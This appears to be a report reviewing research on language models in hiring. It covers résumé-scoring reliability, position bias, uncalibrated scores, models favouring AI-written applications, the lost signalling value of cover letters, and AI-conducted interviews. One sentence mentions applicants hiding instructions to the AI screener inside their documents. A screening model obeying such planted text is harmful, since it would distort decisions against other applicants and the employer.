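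Scores have a similar problem, because a single number doesn't show how much each skill counted. The team estimated how much removing each skill changed the backend scores. Removing SQL lowered the score by 19.6 points with GPT-OSS-120B, 7.7 with MiniMax-M3 and just under 4 with the other two models. Removing automated testing lowered it by 3.7 points with GPT-OSS-120B, but the estimates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra showed a slight increase. The job description lists both skills simply as required.

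A preferred skill can even outweigh a required one. With MiniMax-M3, removing evidence of REST experience lowered the score by 1.7 points, while adding Redis, a tool for storing frequently used data, raised it by 4.3. If those effects add up, an applicant with Redis but no REST would outscore one who meets every requirement but lacks Redis. The study did not combine removals with additions, so this is an extrapolation, but an employer could test it with one extra résumé.

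Checklists avoid hidden weights if their entries are right. All four models reliably noticed the added qualifications but were much less reliable at noticing missing requirements, detecting between 26% (MiniMax-M3) and 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of the removals. This may be because a model assumes, for example, that a backend engineer with three years' experience must have tested code. GPT-4 Turbo made similar assumptions in the résumé-matching study by Vaishampayan and colleagues.

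### What a score of 72 means

If a score of 72 is meant as a 72% chance of doing the job well, it is calibrated when about 72 of every 100 people with that score do the job well. None of these studies tested calibration, and a prompt for "suitability from 0 to 100" doesn't define what the numbers mean.

Roy and colleagues tested whether different models use the scale in the same way. For each model, they found the cutoff that best reproduced its yes-or-no verdicts. The cutoff was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. An employer who moved from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to MiniMax-M3 and kept the cutoff of 73 would therefore reject the fully qualified backend engineer, whose average score is 72.0.

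A cutoff of 53 would not solve the problem, because it reproduces MiniMax-M3's yes-or-no verdicts, which were already too lenient. It would also pass the version without REST, SQL or testing, which scored 59.5. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, even the best cutoff matched the model's own verdicts with a balanced accuracy of only 78% and 80%, respectively. These models often gave a score and a verdict for the same résumé that no single cutoff could reconcile.

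### The order of the candidates

When Roy and colleagues showed the models two résumés at a time, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models chose it less than half the time, though some of their other verdicts may have been ties. When they showed the models four résumés in all 24 possible orders, the strongest one won most often overall, but its chances were highest when it came last and fell the closer it was to the top of the list.

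Other experiments found the opposite. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 options in tasks unrelated to hiring, and most models' picks clustered near the start of the list. Labels could explain part of such an effect. A model can't repeat a whole résumé as its answer, so it replies with a label such as "A", and *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (Du and Liu, 2026) warns that models may favour particular labels as well as particular positions. *Overwhelmed by Choice* checked this by reversing the numbering, and the preference for early options remained.

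The candidates' quality may also affect which position a model favours. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) reports that models favoured the first of two strong candidates but the second of two weak ones, and the middle one of three. This could explain some of the conflicting results, but probably not those of Roy and colleagues, who found that the last place had an advantage both in lists with added qualifications and in lists with missing ones. Employers therefore can't assume a direction when they correct for order, and have to measure it in their own systems.

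Order effects can be as large as the demographic effects that auditors look for. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 40,726 requests about job applicants, loan applicants and emergency patients whose names signalled race and gender. The models rated each case from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four cases at a time with ties allowed.

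When four applications differed in only one detail, whether the name, a hobby or the neighbourhood, the models tied them every time. A tie may simply be the obvious answer for nearly identical texts, so these results are weak evidence of how names affect harder decisions. The researchers therefore also had the models rank applications of differing quality, rotating the names and positions across them.

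In those rankings, the first-listed candidate gained 0.11 places on average, or about one place in every nine lists. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. Both effects are small, and the data are too noisy to establish that order mattered more than demographics. Roy and colleagues' study may have found much larger order effects because it used different models or more closely matched candidates.

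The other candidates in the pool can also influence a comparison. In the attraction effect, known from consumer research, people choose an option more often when a similar but clearly worse one appears beside it. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found the effect when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 selected candidates, and a warning in the prompt did not reduce it. An applicant's chances may therefore depend on whether a similar but weaker candidate also applies.

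The result of a bias test can also depend on whether the model compares résumés or scores them individually. Rozado (2026) describes a study in which models choosing between matched pairs more often picked the résumé with a woman's name, while scores for résumés judged one at a time were closer to parity. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for a similar reversal by race between ratings and rankings and found none in hiring.

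### Wording and layout

Scoring each résumé separately removes the effect of order, but the way an applicant presents the facts can still change the score. Chen and Xiao tested this with their invented candidates, of whom two were well qualified, two borderline and two underqualified for each occupation. They produced five versions of every résumé: the original with bullet points, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one with AI-polished prose and one with jumbled text like that a PDF extractor can produce. An automatic check rejected versions that lost a required fact or added a skill, and 505 of the 510 versions passed.

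Six small open-weight models scored each résumé on its own. The researchers then compared the scores of two candidates for the same job, first with both résumés in the original form and then with both in one of the other forms. In 1,000 such comparisons, the share of decisions that changed ranged from 29% to 46%, depending on the model, with 41% for Mistral 7B and 46% for Gemma 2 2B. For Qwen2.5 7B, jumbled layout changed the most decisions (47%), followed by AI polish (40%), paragraph form (38%) and extra words (25%).

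These figures should be discounted somewhat. A changed decision may correct an earlier mistake, and about a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified, so a change there need not be an error. Chen and Xiao also don't report how often decisions changed when the models scored the same text again. The problem could be worse in practice, however, because real applicants use different templates, while both candidates in a pair always received the same treatment. The largest model tested had only about 8 billion parameters, so the rates may be lower for the much larger leading models of late 2026.

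The instructions to the model also matter, at least for small models. When Chen and Xiao put their prompt into the chat format that Gemma 2 2B was trained on, its accuracy on pairs with a known better candidate doubled from 29% to 58%, but the share of changed decisions rose from 36% to 46%. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their rating instructions twice for five far larger models, and the average rating of job applications stayed between 3.2 and 3.3 out of 5. Individual verdicts could still have changed without moving the average.

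Auditors can also mistake a flaw in the test for an effect of wording. In Vohra and Ravikiran's first analysis, one rewording seemed to lower the ratings of applicants with Black names by 0.32 points, but this was because the test's schedule had mistakenly paired those names with weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference almost disappeared.

### What the remedies cost and what they leave

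The simplest remedy for order effects is to run each comparison in both orders. *Small Changes, Big Impact* did this with 18 models, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and averaging the two results. This doubles the number of requests, which is already high when candidates are compared in pairs. Sixty applicants form 1,770 pairs, so comparing every pair in both orders takes 3,540 requests, while scoring each résumé once takes 60. Longer lists have too many possible orders to try them all, so Du and Liu describe repeatedly shuffling the list at random. They also redesigned and retrained a model to depend less on position, which a recruiter using a chatbot cannot do.

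Averaging the verdicts from both orders cancels a model's preference for a position, but it does not produce a comparison of the candidates if the model never made one. If a model always picks the second résumé, each candidate scores 0.5, as if the model had rated them equal. An employer should therefore keep both verdicts and have a person review the pairs on which they disagree. Averaging also does not remove the influence of a candidate who resembles another but is weaker, because that candidate is in the pool in every order.

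Repeated runs reduce random variation, but five runs cost about five times as much as one. They also show which applicants are so close to the cutoff that their result depends on chance. They can't correct an error that occurs in every run. MiniMax-M3 shortlisted the backend engineer without the three required skills in all 20 runs, and a hundred more would probably only have made the wrong result look more reliable. Combining several models may help if their errors differ, but the study of exam marking concludes that developers have to test for that benefit. The models in that study ranked the answers in much the same order, but some marked more harshly than others.

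With a fixed checklist, a preferred skill cannot make up for a missing requirement. For the backend job, ordinary software could apply the rule "if REST, SQL or testing is absent or unclear, a recruiter reads the résumé". But someone has to write the list for every vacancy and check the entries. The rule still fails when the model marks a missing skill as present, as MiniMax-M3 would often do, and it enforces a badly chosen requirement as strictly as a good one.

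If the employer uses scores, it needs a separate cutoff for each job and model. Roy and colleagues recommend small pilot studies for this. Recruiters could first decide, without seeing any scores, which of a set of past applicants for the backend job deserved an interview. The employer would then choose the cutoff that best separates the two groups and test it on other applicants. This takes recruiters' time, and their mistakes affect the cutoff. A cutoff also can't correct a bad ranking, because any cutoff that admits a strong applicant also admits every weak applicant with a higher score. The employer has to repeat this whenever the prompt or the model changes, and a vendor may update the model without telling its customers.

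## Applications written with AI

Employers used to learn something from a tailored cover letter beyond its contents. To write one for the backend job, an applicant had to read the advertisement, work out what the employer needed and connect it to her experience. Economists call such a letter a signal, a term from Michael Spence's work in 1973. A signal is an action that reveals a hidden quality, such as ability or real interest in the job, because it is easier for people who have that quality.

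Suppose that a tailored letter costs a capable engineer $c_H$ in time and effort and a weak one $c_L$, and that the better chance of getting the job is worth $B$ to each of them. The letter separates them when

$$c_H < B < c_L$$

because only the capable engineer then finds it worth writing. The employer can infer her ability from the letter even if every fact in it is already in her résumé. If a language model writes the letter in ten seconds, both costs fall almost to zero, both engineers send one, and the employer learns nothing from receiving it. Real letters also contain facts, and costs differ by degrees, so how much information employers lose is an empirical matter.

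### What happened to letters on a freelance market

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for one-off digital jobs and attach a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to answer nine questions about each proposal it graded, such as whether the worker had clearly read the details of the job, and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 18. They measured effort as the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT was released.

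Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. The same worker scored higher when she spent longer on a proposal, and hired workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same increase in score was equivalent to cutting the bid by about $15, and the score no longer predicted five-star work. Proposals written with the website's own AI tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, those that took longer tended to score lower.

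Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million letters on the same website from the months around that tool's launch in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks, defined here as private conversations that employers started with applicants, fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, as one would expect if employers couldn't tell which letters were written with it. Employers instead relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%.

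Galdin and Silbert's most quoted result comes from a simulated market, in which employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often when letters lost their value. The researchers fitted an economic model to data from before ChatGPT, then removed the letters entirely, so that workers competed on price and on visible characteristics such as reputation. Able workers lost partly because they tended to have higher costs and couldn't compete on price. Average wages fell by 5% in the simulation, whereas Cui and colleagues found no change in actual wages or total hiring in the five months after the launch. Both results could be right, since real letters lost only part of their value and five months is a short time.

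### Job advertisements lose information too

Applicants also used to be able to take a long, specific job post as a sign that the employer was serious about hiring. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton (2025) tested what happens when AI writes the post. According to an earlier version of the paper, *More, but Worse* (2024), an online labour market randomly offered AI-written first drafts to some of 181,962 new employers in June and July 2023, and about 75% of those who received the offer accepted.

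In an experiment by Wiles and Horton, employers who were offered AI-written drafts of job posts were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but the number of hires did not rise. Some of the additional posts came from employers who had little intention of hiring, and the AI drafts were more generic. MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* gives the example of a request for four years of Python becoming a request for an experienced go-getter. Wiles and Horton estimate that jobseekers' wasted time cost six times as much per post as employers saved. The experiment gave AI only to employers, so it doesn't show what happens when jobseekers have it too.

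### Better writing can also help

In *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) found no sign that help with writing misleads employers, as it would if good writing were only a signal. Their experiment randomly gave writing assistance to some of nearly half a million jobseekers. Those who received it were 8% more likely to be hired, and employers seemed no less satisfied with them. The researchers' explanation is that clear writing makes it easier to see what an applicant can do. But the tool predated ChatGPT and only corrected text that applicants had written themselves.

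Full drafting help had less effect in *Labor Market Signals*, a Dutch experiment by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues. They asked 137 students to write letters to one of four large companies and let some of them use ChatGPT. Recruiters from those companies, who didn't know which students had used it, rated the ChatGPT group's letters more than 0.2 standard deviations higher but were no more likely to want to interview the applicants. ChatGPT improved standard parts of the letters, such as introductions, but not the applicants' accounts of their motivation, which recruiters cared about more. Weaker applicants' letters improved most, which made the letters a poorer guide to which applicants were strong.

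### When the screener grades its own prose

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own text above comparable text by others. It is easy to confuse with a general preference for fluent, polished writing. Suppose GPT gives its own cover letters an average score of 8 and human letters a 6. If Claude also gives the two sets 8 and 6, the gap reflects a preference both models share. If Claude gives them 7 and 6, one point of GPT's two-point gap is self-preference. A test therefore needs several evaluators grading the same texts, or an independent measure of quality.

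In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) used 2,245 human-written résumés from before LLMs were common. They removed the opening summary from each and had models write a new one from the rest of the résumé. They then gave each model its own summary and the human-written one for the same person, without the rest of the résumé or a job description, and had it pick the stronger.

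The five larger models favoured their own summaries over human-written ones by 67 to 82 percentage points after the researchers controlled for features such as length, tone and vocabulary. These figures are differences between two probabilities, though they are often reported as how often a model picks its own summary. GPT-4o's 82 points mean that it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%. The models also chose their own summaries in cases where human judges preferred the person's version, though only three judges assessed each comparison.

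Much of this self-preference is probably a preference for AI prose in general. It largely disappeared when models compared their own summaries with another model's. DeepSeek-V3 still favoured its own summaries by 12 to 15.5 points after the same controls, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. When human judgments were used to measure quality, none of the three models tested showed a statistically significant preference for its own summaries over another model's.

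Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool had two entries for each of five people, one with the person's own summary and one with a summary written by the evaluating model, which then chose four of the ten entries. The entries with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. Wording had more influence in this test than it would among applicants with different qualifications, because each person's two entries differed only in the summary.

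### When every applicant uses AI

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested whether it matters which model an applicant uses. They paired each of ten job descriptions with fifty real CVs, half of them close matches for the job and half moderate matches. Eleven models each wrote a cover letter for every candidate, 5,500 in total. Nine of those models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10, four times each, on the CV alone, the letter alone and both together, producing 414,000 evaluations.

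Their preference gap measures how much an evaluator $e$ favours a writer $w$. If $s_{e,j,c,w}$ is the score for candidate $c$ in job $j$ with a letter by $w$, and $\bar{s}_{e,j,c}$ is the average that the same evaluator gives that candidate across all eleven letters, then

$$\Delta(e,w) = \frac{1}{500} \sum_{j,c} \left( s_{e,j,c,w} - \bar{s}_{e,j,c} \right)$$

where 500 is the number of candidates. The candidate's quality cancels out, because each person is compared only with herself. When evaluators saw only the letter, the average gap ran from +0.45 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to −0.53 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs on a laptop. With the CV as well, the highest average gap was only +0.12. For comparison, close and moderate matches differed by about 2.1 points in that condition.

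The gaps shrink because the CV supplies facts that stay the same whoever writes the letter. An evaluator who has the CV can see whether the candidate has used SQL, for example, instead of having to judge her through the letter's prose alone. Once evaluators had the CV, the correlation between their judgments of which model had written the best letter fell from 0.63 to 0.27, but they still agreed closely on which candidates were strong.

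Self-preference in the strict sense was small. With both documents, DeepSeek V4 Flash rated its own letters 0.22 points above its average, GPT-5-mini 0.19 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.14. But the nine evaluators together also rated these three models' letters above average. Subtracting that shared preference leaves a self-preference of about 0.12, 0.07 and 0.02 points, respectively.

Even small gaps can matter near a cutoff. For each evaluator, Pagan and colleagues gave the 25 candidates with the best CV scores letters written by one model and the other 25 letters written by another, then counted how many weaker candidates moved into the top half. About 8% of the strong candidates, or two in 25, lost their places even when the same model wrote every letter. In the worst pairing, where the strong candidates used Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker ones DeepSeek V3.2, a further 7.3%, or 1.8 in 25, lost theirs.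 With GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator, the additional number reached 3.2 in 25. A real pool would mix the tools more evenly, so fewer strong candidates would lose their places.

### Why one effect looks so much larger

The biggest difference is that Xu and colleagues compared AI text with human text, while Pagan and colleagues compared AI letters only with each other. Models' preference for AI prose therefore affects only the first result.

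The measured preference also depends on whether a model scores texts separately or has to choose between them. If a model would always score one summary 7.1 and the other 7.0, the difference in scores is trivial, but in a forced choice the model would pick the first every time, a preference of 100 points. Xu and colleagues' evaluators had to choose between two accounts of the same person, so only the wording could decide the choice. Pagan and colleagues' evaluators scored candidates one at a time, with the CV in view, and the displacement test counted only cases where a letter reversed a difference in CV scores.

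The larger figures are therefore more relevant to near-ties, and the smaller ones to a whole list of applicants who all use AI. Pagan and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because people who write without AI probably fare worse. That is plausible, but neither experiment scored human-written letters alongside a full CV, so the size of that disadvantage in ordinary screening is unknown.

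### Who loses

Applicants who write for themselves stand to lose the most if an LLM does the screening, followed by those who use weak models. When the CV was included, letters by Llama 3.1 8B won only 36% of comparisons with other models' letters. Pagan and colleagues argue that this hurts poorer applicants, who can't pay for better tools. The link to income is uncertain, because free chatbots also exist, and the Dutch students used one. Even so, a strong applicant rejected because of her choice of tool never learns the reason, whereas an interviewer may still catch a weak applicant who passes the screening.

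When employers stop trusting cover letters and look at work history instead, newcomers have little to show. But people who used to write poor letters benefit from AI. Cui and colleagues found that an AI tool improved tailoring most for workers who had previously tailored their letters least.

### What employers can do

An employer can ignore cover letters so that their style doesn't affect the decision, but applicants also use AI on their résumés, and Chen and Xiao's test showed that AI polish alone can reverse a small model's decisions. Ignoring letters also discards whatever information they still hold. On Freelancer.com, workers who spent more time editing their AI drafts received more offers, though the editing may not have been the reason.

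Xu and colleagues tried two changes to the screener. In one, they told it to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text. In the other, they took a majority vote among the evaluator and two very small models. The table shows the remaining preference for the model's own summaries over human ones, in percentage points.

| Evaluator | No change | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
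| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The vote reduces the bias more, but two weak models can outvote a strong one. One of the weak models, Llama 3.2 3B, scored the better candidate higher in only 55% of pairs in Chen and Xiao's test. An employer would have to check that the vote hadn't made the screener less accurate.

Choosing an evaluator that is less affected by the writer takes little effort, but the right choice depends on the documents. In Pagan and colleagues' ranking of evaluators, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most affected by the writer when it was given only letters and the least affected when it was also given the CV. An employer should therefore compare evaluators on the documents it will give them. Some applicants also hide instructions to the screener in their documents, and protection against this varies by model.

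Employers can use work samples to judge skill directly, now that written applications reveal less about it. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live tests for more valuable jobs, or hiring someone for the first 10% of a project before offering the rest. For the backend job, an applicant could fix a small fault in a program while an engineer watches. Live tests take staff time, so they suit a shortlist better than a thousand applicants. A trial contract is hard to accept for someone who already has a job. Applicants can use AI to complete a task at home, just as they can use it to write a letter.

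Detecting AI text is the least promising remedy. Cui and colleagues describe current detection tools as error-prone, and the recruiters tested by Abbas Nejad and colleagues did no better than chance. If 200 of 1,000 applicants used AI, a detector that flags 90% of AI-written letters and 5% of human-written ones would correctly flag 180 applicants and wrongly flag 40. Even a correct flag is little evidence of whether the applicant can do the job, especially if the job allows the same tools.

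## AI interviews and the prediction of success at work

As written applications become less informative, employers rely more on interviews, which language models can now conduct by voice at any hour. An interview helps an employer choose well only if its scores predict later outcomes, such as job performance or retention. Researchers call the strength of this prediction predictive validity and usually express it as a correlation, $r$.

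In *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, automated scores had an average correlation of 0.24 with outcomes outside the interview, in samples from five organisations. Suppose that the outcome is job performance and that both measures follow a bell curve. The chance that an applicant who scores in the top half will also perform in the top half is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

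With a correlation of $r = 0.24$ between interview scores and job performance, an applicant who scores in the top half has a 58% chance of performing in the top half, compared with 42% for an applicant who scores in the bottom half. The score is a weak predictor for any one person, but it can be useful to an employer that hires hundreds. Predictive validity is also hard to measure because rejected applicants have no record in the job, which is known as the selective labels problem.

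### Why structured interviews predict better

In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same job-related questions, and the interviewer rates the answers on a scale fixed in advance. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems interesting. One applicant for a backend job may spend half an hour discussing database design and another discussing a shared interest in cycling. Their scores will then differ partly because they were asked about different things.

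A standard formula shows how such inconsistency weakens prediction. If an interview free of measurement error would have a correlation of $r_{\text{true}}$ with performance, the real interview has

$$r = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

If $r_{\text{true}}$ is 0.5, raising reliability from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the correlation from 0.32 to 0.45. Structure also keeps the questions on what the job requires. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) cites a long line of research in which structured assessments predicted performance better than résumés or unstructured interviews. Because these assessments are expensive, employers have mostly reserved them for the last few candidates.

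An AI interviewer can follow the same guide thousands of times, so it could bring structure to the early interviews that busy recruiters cut short. But "AI interview" can mean that the model asks the questions, scores the answers or decides who advances, and success in one role is little evidence of success in the others. For example, a model could ask questions that draw out excellent answers but score those answers badly.

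### An experiment with 70,884 applications

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested a model that only asked the questions. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications for 48 job postings paying about $280 to $435 a month. Of these, 67,056 were eligible, and the experiment randomly assigned 40,103 to an AI voice agent, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

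The AI and human interviewers followed the same guide of up to 14 topics, and both could ask follow-up questions. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. Applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer. The AI agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would decide.

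| Share of all assigned applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Were still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |

For every 1,000 applicants, AI interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more starts and eight more people still in the job a month later. All three differences are far larger than chance would explain. *AI Automation of Job Interviews* (Tinbergen Institute, 2025), a later abstract, reports a 16 to 18% gain in retention for periods of up to four months.

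The retention figures are easy to misread because they count all applicants, including those who never received an offer. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that AI interviews made people who accepted an offer and started work 6% more likely to stay. In the paper, that 6% covers everyone who accepted an offer, whether or not they started. Among those who started, the paper's counts give a one-month retention rate of about 82% in both groups. AI interviews therefore gave the firm more workers, who stayed at about the same rate as the others. This is still a good result, because a firm that makes more offers to the same pool would normally expect to reach weaker applicants.

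Evidence on how well the new workers did the job is limited. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report "no decline in the productivity of hired workers". This is evidence that hiring more workers didn't lower their quality, but it doesn't show that the AI interviews picked better workers.

Offers may have risen because the AI interviews covered more topics. In the transcripts, half of the AI interviews covered ten or more, compared with a quarter of the human ones, and recruiters tended to favour applicants with fuller interviews. Recruiters gave the AI interviews an average score of 2.01 out of 3 and their own interviews 1.90, although applicants in the AI group did slightly worse on the English test.

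Recruiters conducted the human interviews they judged, but they judged the AI interviews from a recording and a transcript. This difference complicates the explanation above, because some of the effect may come from having someone other than the interviewer judge the interview. A firm could do that without AI by having recruiters review one another's interviews. The recruiters also seem to have trusted the AI interviews less, since they gave the interview score less weight in those cases and the language test more.

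Customer service work consists largely of talking to strangers in English, so a phone interview for these jobs is partly a sample of the work, as it would not be for a backend engineer. Jabarian cautions in the Chicago Booth article that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. He took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended. AI interviews also save less labour than they appear to, because recruiters needed about twice as long to review them, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

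### AI interviews for technical jobs

Aka and colleagues tested, on jobs much closer to the backend vacancy, a system that asks the interview questions and scores the answers. Two of the four researchers work for micro1, the recruitment platform that developed the system. In a 30 to 40 minute interview, the model asks about each required skill, follows up on the answers and sets a short coding task. It then writes a report that rates each skill on a four-point scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior".

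In the first experiment, every candidate had completed the AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the report. In the second, the platform randomly assigned applicants for a junior frontend job to either an AI interview invitation or ordinary résumé screening. Recruiters then drew up shortlists, and hiring managers interviewed the finalists without knowing which group each finalist came from.

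| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 4,323 | 34,493 |
| Finalists | 140 | 70 |
| Passed the final interview, résumé screening only | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| Passed the final interview, with AI interview | 46.1% | 54.3% |
| Difference in percentage points (standard error) | 17.5 (8.5) | 20.0 (11.8) |

The standard errors are large because few people reached the final interview. The 95% confidence intervals for the gain run from roughly 1 to 34 points in the first experiment and from −3 to 43 in the second. In the second experiment, 19 of 35 finalists passed in one group and 12 of 35 in the other, a difference of seven people. When the researchers randomly shuffled the group labels, they got a difference at least that large about 15% of the time. Adjusting for candidates' characteristics raised the estimates to 28.7 and 26.2 points.

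The AI report may improve predictions most for junior candidates, whose résumés contain less. Both experiments covered only junior roles, so this comparison comes from a separate analysis of 4,372 past candidates. Adding the AI report to the usual information raised the AUC for predicting who would pass the final interview from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior candidates and from 0.78 to 0.86 for the rest.

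Part of the gain probably comes from checking the skills that candidates claim on their résumés. In the second experiment, 21% of those who completed the AI interview had listed at least one required skill that the model then rated "Not Familiar". An independent developer who read 60 of the transcripts agreed with the model on 96% of skill ratings, so the model judged the transcripts well, but a nervous candidate may know more than they say in an interview.

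### Why passing another interview is weaker evidence

The final interview in these experiments measures some of the same things as the AI interview. Someone who explains technical ideas fluently under questioning will tend to do well in both, even if her code is no better than anyone else's. The hiring manager may also make the same errors as the model, such as scoring a confident answer as a knowledgeable one. In the second experiment, finalists from the AI group had already answered questions on the three skills the job required, which may have served as practice for the final interview.

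Aka and colleagues had no data on productivity or retention after hiring. Their results show that an AI interview helps to predict how a human interviewer will judge a candidate, which saves hiring managers time even if it doesn't predict how well the candidate will do the job. To test whether it does, an employer filling the backend job could, for example, compare interview scores with colleagues' ratings of the new engineers' code after six months.

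### The applicants who drop out

In the second experiment, 75% of the applicants the platform invited to the AI interview did not complete it. The other 6,400 or so competed for 35 final interviews. The system saved the employer time partly by having these applicants spend a total of 3,200 to 4,300 hours on the AI interview.

Experience, education, gender and résumé quality together explained less than 1% of the variation in who finished, so those who dropped out were not obviously weaker, though women were slightly more likely to drop out. Five months later, 21% of those who completed but failed the AI interview listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who did not complete it. Aka and colleagues infer that people who finished were looking for work more actively.

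In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) studied interviews in which applicants record answers for an AI to assess. According to Aka and colleagues' summary, requiring such an interview for American technology jobs reduced the number of applicants who continued by about 53%, with the largest drops among women and the most qualified applicants.

When candidates drop out of an AI interview, the system can also have more influence over who is shortlisted than its designers intended. Recruiters at micro1 were free to shortlist people who had skipped the interview, but they didn't consider them. The platform also marked 287 candidates as having passed, which made them easy for recruiters to find.

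### Scoring the answers

Early tests of language models as interview scorers gave mixed results. In *Towards Smarter Hiring*, Maity, Deroy and Sarkar (2025) used 3,890 short answers from practice interviews with students in Asia who spoke English as a second language. Three HR managers and nine models scored each answer from 0 to 5 on six qualities, including fluency, relevance and grammar. The best of the models was GPT-4 Turbo from 2023.

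GPT-4 Turbo's average scores were within 0.33 points of the managers' on every quality. But a model can match the managers' averages without being able to tell strong answers from weak ones. Kendall's tau measures how similarly two raters order the same answers, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. GPT-4 Turbo's tau with the managers ranged from only 0.19 for coherence to 0.44 for tone. The model also missed many of the repetitions and grammatical errors that the managers found.

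Newer models agree with people much better, at least on research interviews and practice conversations. In *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), GPT-5.4 rated excerpts from research interviews and reached an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74 with the typical human rating, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The human raters agreed with each other about as much. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) found the same pattern for conflict resolution and project management, but the experts in that study agreed only moderately with each other, so their level of agreement was easier to match.

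A model that agrees with human raters may still fail to distinguish one skill from another. In *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments*, 117 people wrote answers to questions about collaboration, communication, leadership and critical thinking, plus a neutral question. A language model's scores for the four skills were strongly correlated with one another and with the score for the neutral question. The scores probably reflect, in part, something general, such as how well people write, so a leadership score may mostly measure writing ability.

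*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) had nine recent models rate ten sample answers to common interview questions on a five-point scale from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire". "Leaning Hire" made up 77% of the 4,600 ratings, and none were "No Hire". Test-retest reliability ranged from 0.16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.85 for GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini consistently gave different ratings to the same answers about conflict and tough feedback.

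These results probably exaggerate the problem. All ten answers came from a popular collection of model answers, so they may have been similar in quality, which would lower the intraclass correlations. The study had no human ratings for comparison. It also attributes differences of up to two grades to the type of question, but each question had its own answer, so the answers could also account for the differences. The gap between versions of the same model is harder to explain in these ways.

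### Follow-up questions and turn-taking

When an applicant in a structured interview says that she "worked on the database", the interviewer needs to ask what she did, but the more these follow-up questions vary, the less comparable the interviews become. In their revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel describe the AI interviews as more consistent than the human ones while still responsive to each applicant. Applicants rated the flow of follow-up questions about equally in both groups.

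An AI interviewer's follow-up question can give away the answer. A candidate can simply say yes to "You tested your code automatically, didn't you?" but needs knowledge to answer "How did you check that it worked?" *InterviewPlayground* (2026) uses a language model to check AI interviewers for leading questions, unclear questions and failure to adapt. On these and related measures, the model's ratings agreed with those of human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, which was only moderately. The tests used research interviews, but an employer could run the same checks on job interviews.

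A typical voice agent combines three systems. Speech recognition turns the applicant's words into text, a language model writes the reply, and a speech generator reads it aloud. Each step adds delay, and Jabarian and Henkel warn that long delays can disrupt the conversation and put applicants under stress. But a system that replies too quickly may treat a pause for thought as the end of an answer. It could repeatedly interrupt someone who stammers, so the employer needs to be able to make the system wait longer before replying.

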